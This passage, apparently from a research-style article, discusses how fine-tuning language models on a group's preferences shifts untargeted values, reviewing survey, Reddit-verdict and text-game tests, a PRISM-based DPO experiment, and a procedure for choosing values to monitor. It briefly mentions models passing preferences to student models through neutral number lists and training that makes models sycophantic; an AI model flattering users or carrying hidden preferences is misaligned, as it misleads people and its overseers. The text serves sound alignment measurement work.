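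Even the small changes in other values may not be side effects of changing the target value. The Falcon model trained to rate hedonism lower didn't lower it at all on new statements, yet its ratings of other values still moved by 0.24, close to that model's average of 0.31. Fine-tuning in general, or randomness in the answers, could account for most of that movement. Nie and colleagues also trained a control on unchanged ratings, and the movement in its ratings would be the right baseline to subtract.

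Stable ratings are also weak evidence of stable behaviour. Nie and colleagues tested their models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Training to lower conformity reduced the models' conformity ratings by 1.9 to 3.1 points but moved their verdicts slightly in the wrong direction. The conformity statements were mostly about restraint and following rules. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the verdicts moved slightly in the expected direction in all three models.

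If a target value can change in a survey without changing the verdicts, the survey might also miss changes in untargeted values that do affect the verdicts. The Reddit test can't show whether this happened, because it used only posts about the value being trained. A third test, in which the models played text-based adventure games, hints that it did. Lowering achievement reduced the models' scores, as intended, but it also reduced their ethical violations, though only very slightly for Llama. No question in the ten-value survey would have predicted the drop in violations.

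### Preferences carried by neutral conversations

A group's choices might also change a model's opinions even when none of the training conversations are about opinions. One reason to suspect this is that a model can pass a preference to a student model through text as neutral as lists of numbers. Two Stanford students tested this with people's choices from PRISM. They used only conversations that participants had started without being asked to discuss values or controversies, and took about 600 pairs from raters in each of four countries, the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on each country's pairs with DPO.

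The main test compared the four models' answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in each country. If opinions had carried over, each model should have matched its own country's public better than the other models did. The US and UK models did so by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Chilean and Mexican models did slightly worse than the others on their own countries. All four intervals for these differences included zero. Every model was closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, probably because of what the starting model had already learned.

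The two models differed slightly in style on 30 neutral prompts. The US model used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the UK model asked more questions. These were three of 22 features tested, and about one would show a difference by chance. The intervals also treated several answers to the same prompt as independent, which can make them too narrow. A classifier using all 22 features identified the correct model 52.7% of the time, ranging from 46% to 61% across five splits of the data, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Two models trained on the same country's pairs with different seeds might differ in style just as much.

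The result on opinions is evidence against a large effect, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate one. The model was tiny, the datasets were small, and the chosen and rejected answers to everyday questions may have barely differed in the values they expressed. The Chilean and Mexican comparisons used only a few hundred survey questions, against about 1,000 for the other two countries. The same procedure could be repeated on PRISM's conversations about values and controversies. If even those produced no own-country advantage, the method would be too insensitive for the result on everyday questions to mean much.

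### Why estimates of the spread differ

Studies that measure few values are likely to miss the ones that shift. Suppose one value in 20 shifts seriously after training. The chance of measuring at least one such value is 5% for a study that measures one other value, 37% for nine, and 96% for 65. A study that measures only one or two other values and finds no change in them therefore does not rule out large side effects elsewhere.

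The strength of training matters too, because a model that has barely changed can't have large side effects. Dividing each side effect by the change in the target value adjusts for this. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) defines such a ratio, but it becomes unstable when the target value hardly changes. In one of the paper's DPO runs, the target had changed by 0.005 at the first checkpoint and by 0.125 at a later one. A shift of 0.01 in another value would give a ratio of 2 at the first and 0.08 at the later one. The developer should therefore report both changes as well as the ratio.

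Side effects may also keep growing after the target has stopped improving. In the same run, the gain on the target was 0.120 after 120 steps and 0.109 after 348, while Chen and Shen's index of how closely the values move together rose from 0.126 to 0.158. This was a single run, but it is a reason to measure side effects at several checkpoints and consider releasing an earlier one.

Differences between measures probably cause the most confusion. The following four can give different answers about the same model:

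- Adherence in conflicts, which Liu and colleagues used. Each scenario sets two values against each other, so a gain for one is largely a loss for another.
- Frequency in free text, which Arora and colleagues used. One answer can express both honesty and empathy, so many values can rise together.
- Survey ratings, which Nie and colleagues used. These can change without a matching change in behaviour.
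- Co-movement, which Chen and Shen's index measures. It is based on the correlations between shifts in different values across scenarios.

How much values move together is different from how much they change. If training raises caution by exactly ten points in every scenario, caution has changed a great deal, but that change has no correlation with changes in other values. Chen and Shen's scores for models steered by prompts are also low, at 0.09 to 0.15. If the index leaves out each value's correlation with itself, as scores below 1 require, these scores correspond to typical correlations between values of only 0.03 to 0.05. These low scores don't contradict the large average shifts that Liu and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things.

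### Choosing which values to monitor

For a panel that voted only on political balance, the developer could choose the other values to monitor like this:

1. **Look for other values in the panel's pairs.** A judge model can label which response in each pair is gentler, more cautious or more flattering. If the panel's chosen answers were also the more cautious ones in 70% of the pairs, caution belongs on the list. Movva and colleagues' method can suggest features that nobody thought to label.
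2. **Rank a long list of values by persona vector.** The developer can start from the 66 values in Liu and colleagues' study, compute the vectors on the starting model, and compare each with the vector for political balance. The ten most similar values are the likeliest to rise, and the ten least similar are the likeliest to fall.
3. **Add values for which even an unlikely change would be serious.** These include factual accuracy, refusing dangerous requests, responding well to someone in crisis, and sycophancy. A judge model can help to extend this part of the list, but its warnings need ranking. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a judge that rated 3,602 values from 1 to 5 for the risk that rewarding them too heavily would make a model sycophantic. It gave 2,072 of them a 3 or more, which is too many to monitor, but only 15 got a 5.
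4. **Add about ten values at random.** The first three steps find only the side effects that someone or something predicted. If two of the ten random values shift seriously, many unmonitored ones probably have too, and the list needs to be longer. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values into four clusters, concerned with relationships, rigour, the welfare of society and professional integrity, and drawing from all four would spread the sample. The boundaries are rough, since clusters built from a different model matched these only moderately.
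5. **Set a margin for each value before training.** For crisis responses, the developer might set a guardrail, as in an A/B test, that allows a fall of no more than 2 percentage points. For values with no obvious limit, they can test for any change and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.
6. **Measure every arm with free-text prompts on ordinary subjects.** With 35 values, 200 prompts for each and three training runs in each of two arms, this takes 42,000 answers, which a judge model can score. People should check the judge on each value that appears to have moved.

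If a monitored value shifts, the developer can compare the result with the arm trained on the usual raters' choices to see whether the panel's input caused the shift. The developer can then add training pairs that keep that value stable, much as Nie and colleagues did with their survey ratings, and measure all the monitored values again, because the added pairs can also have side effects.
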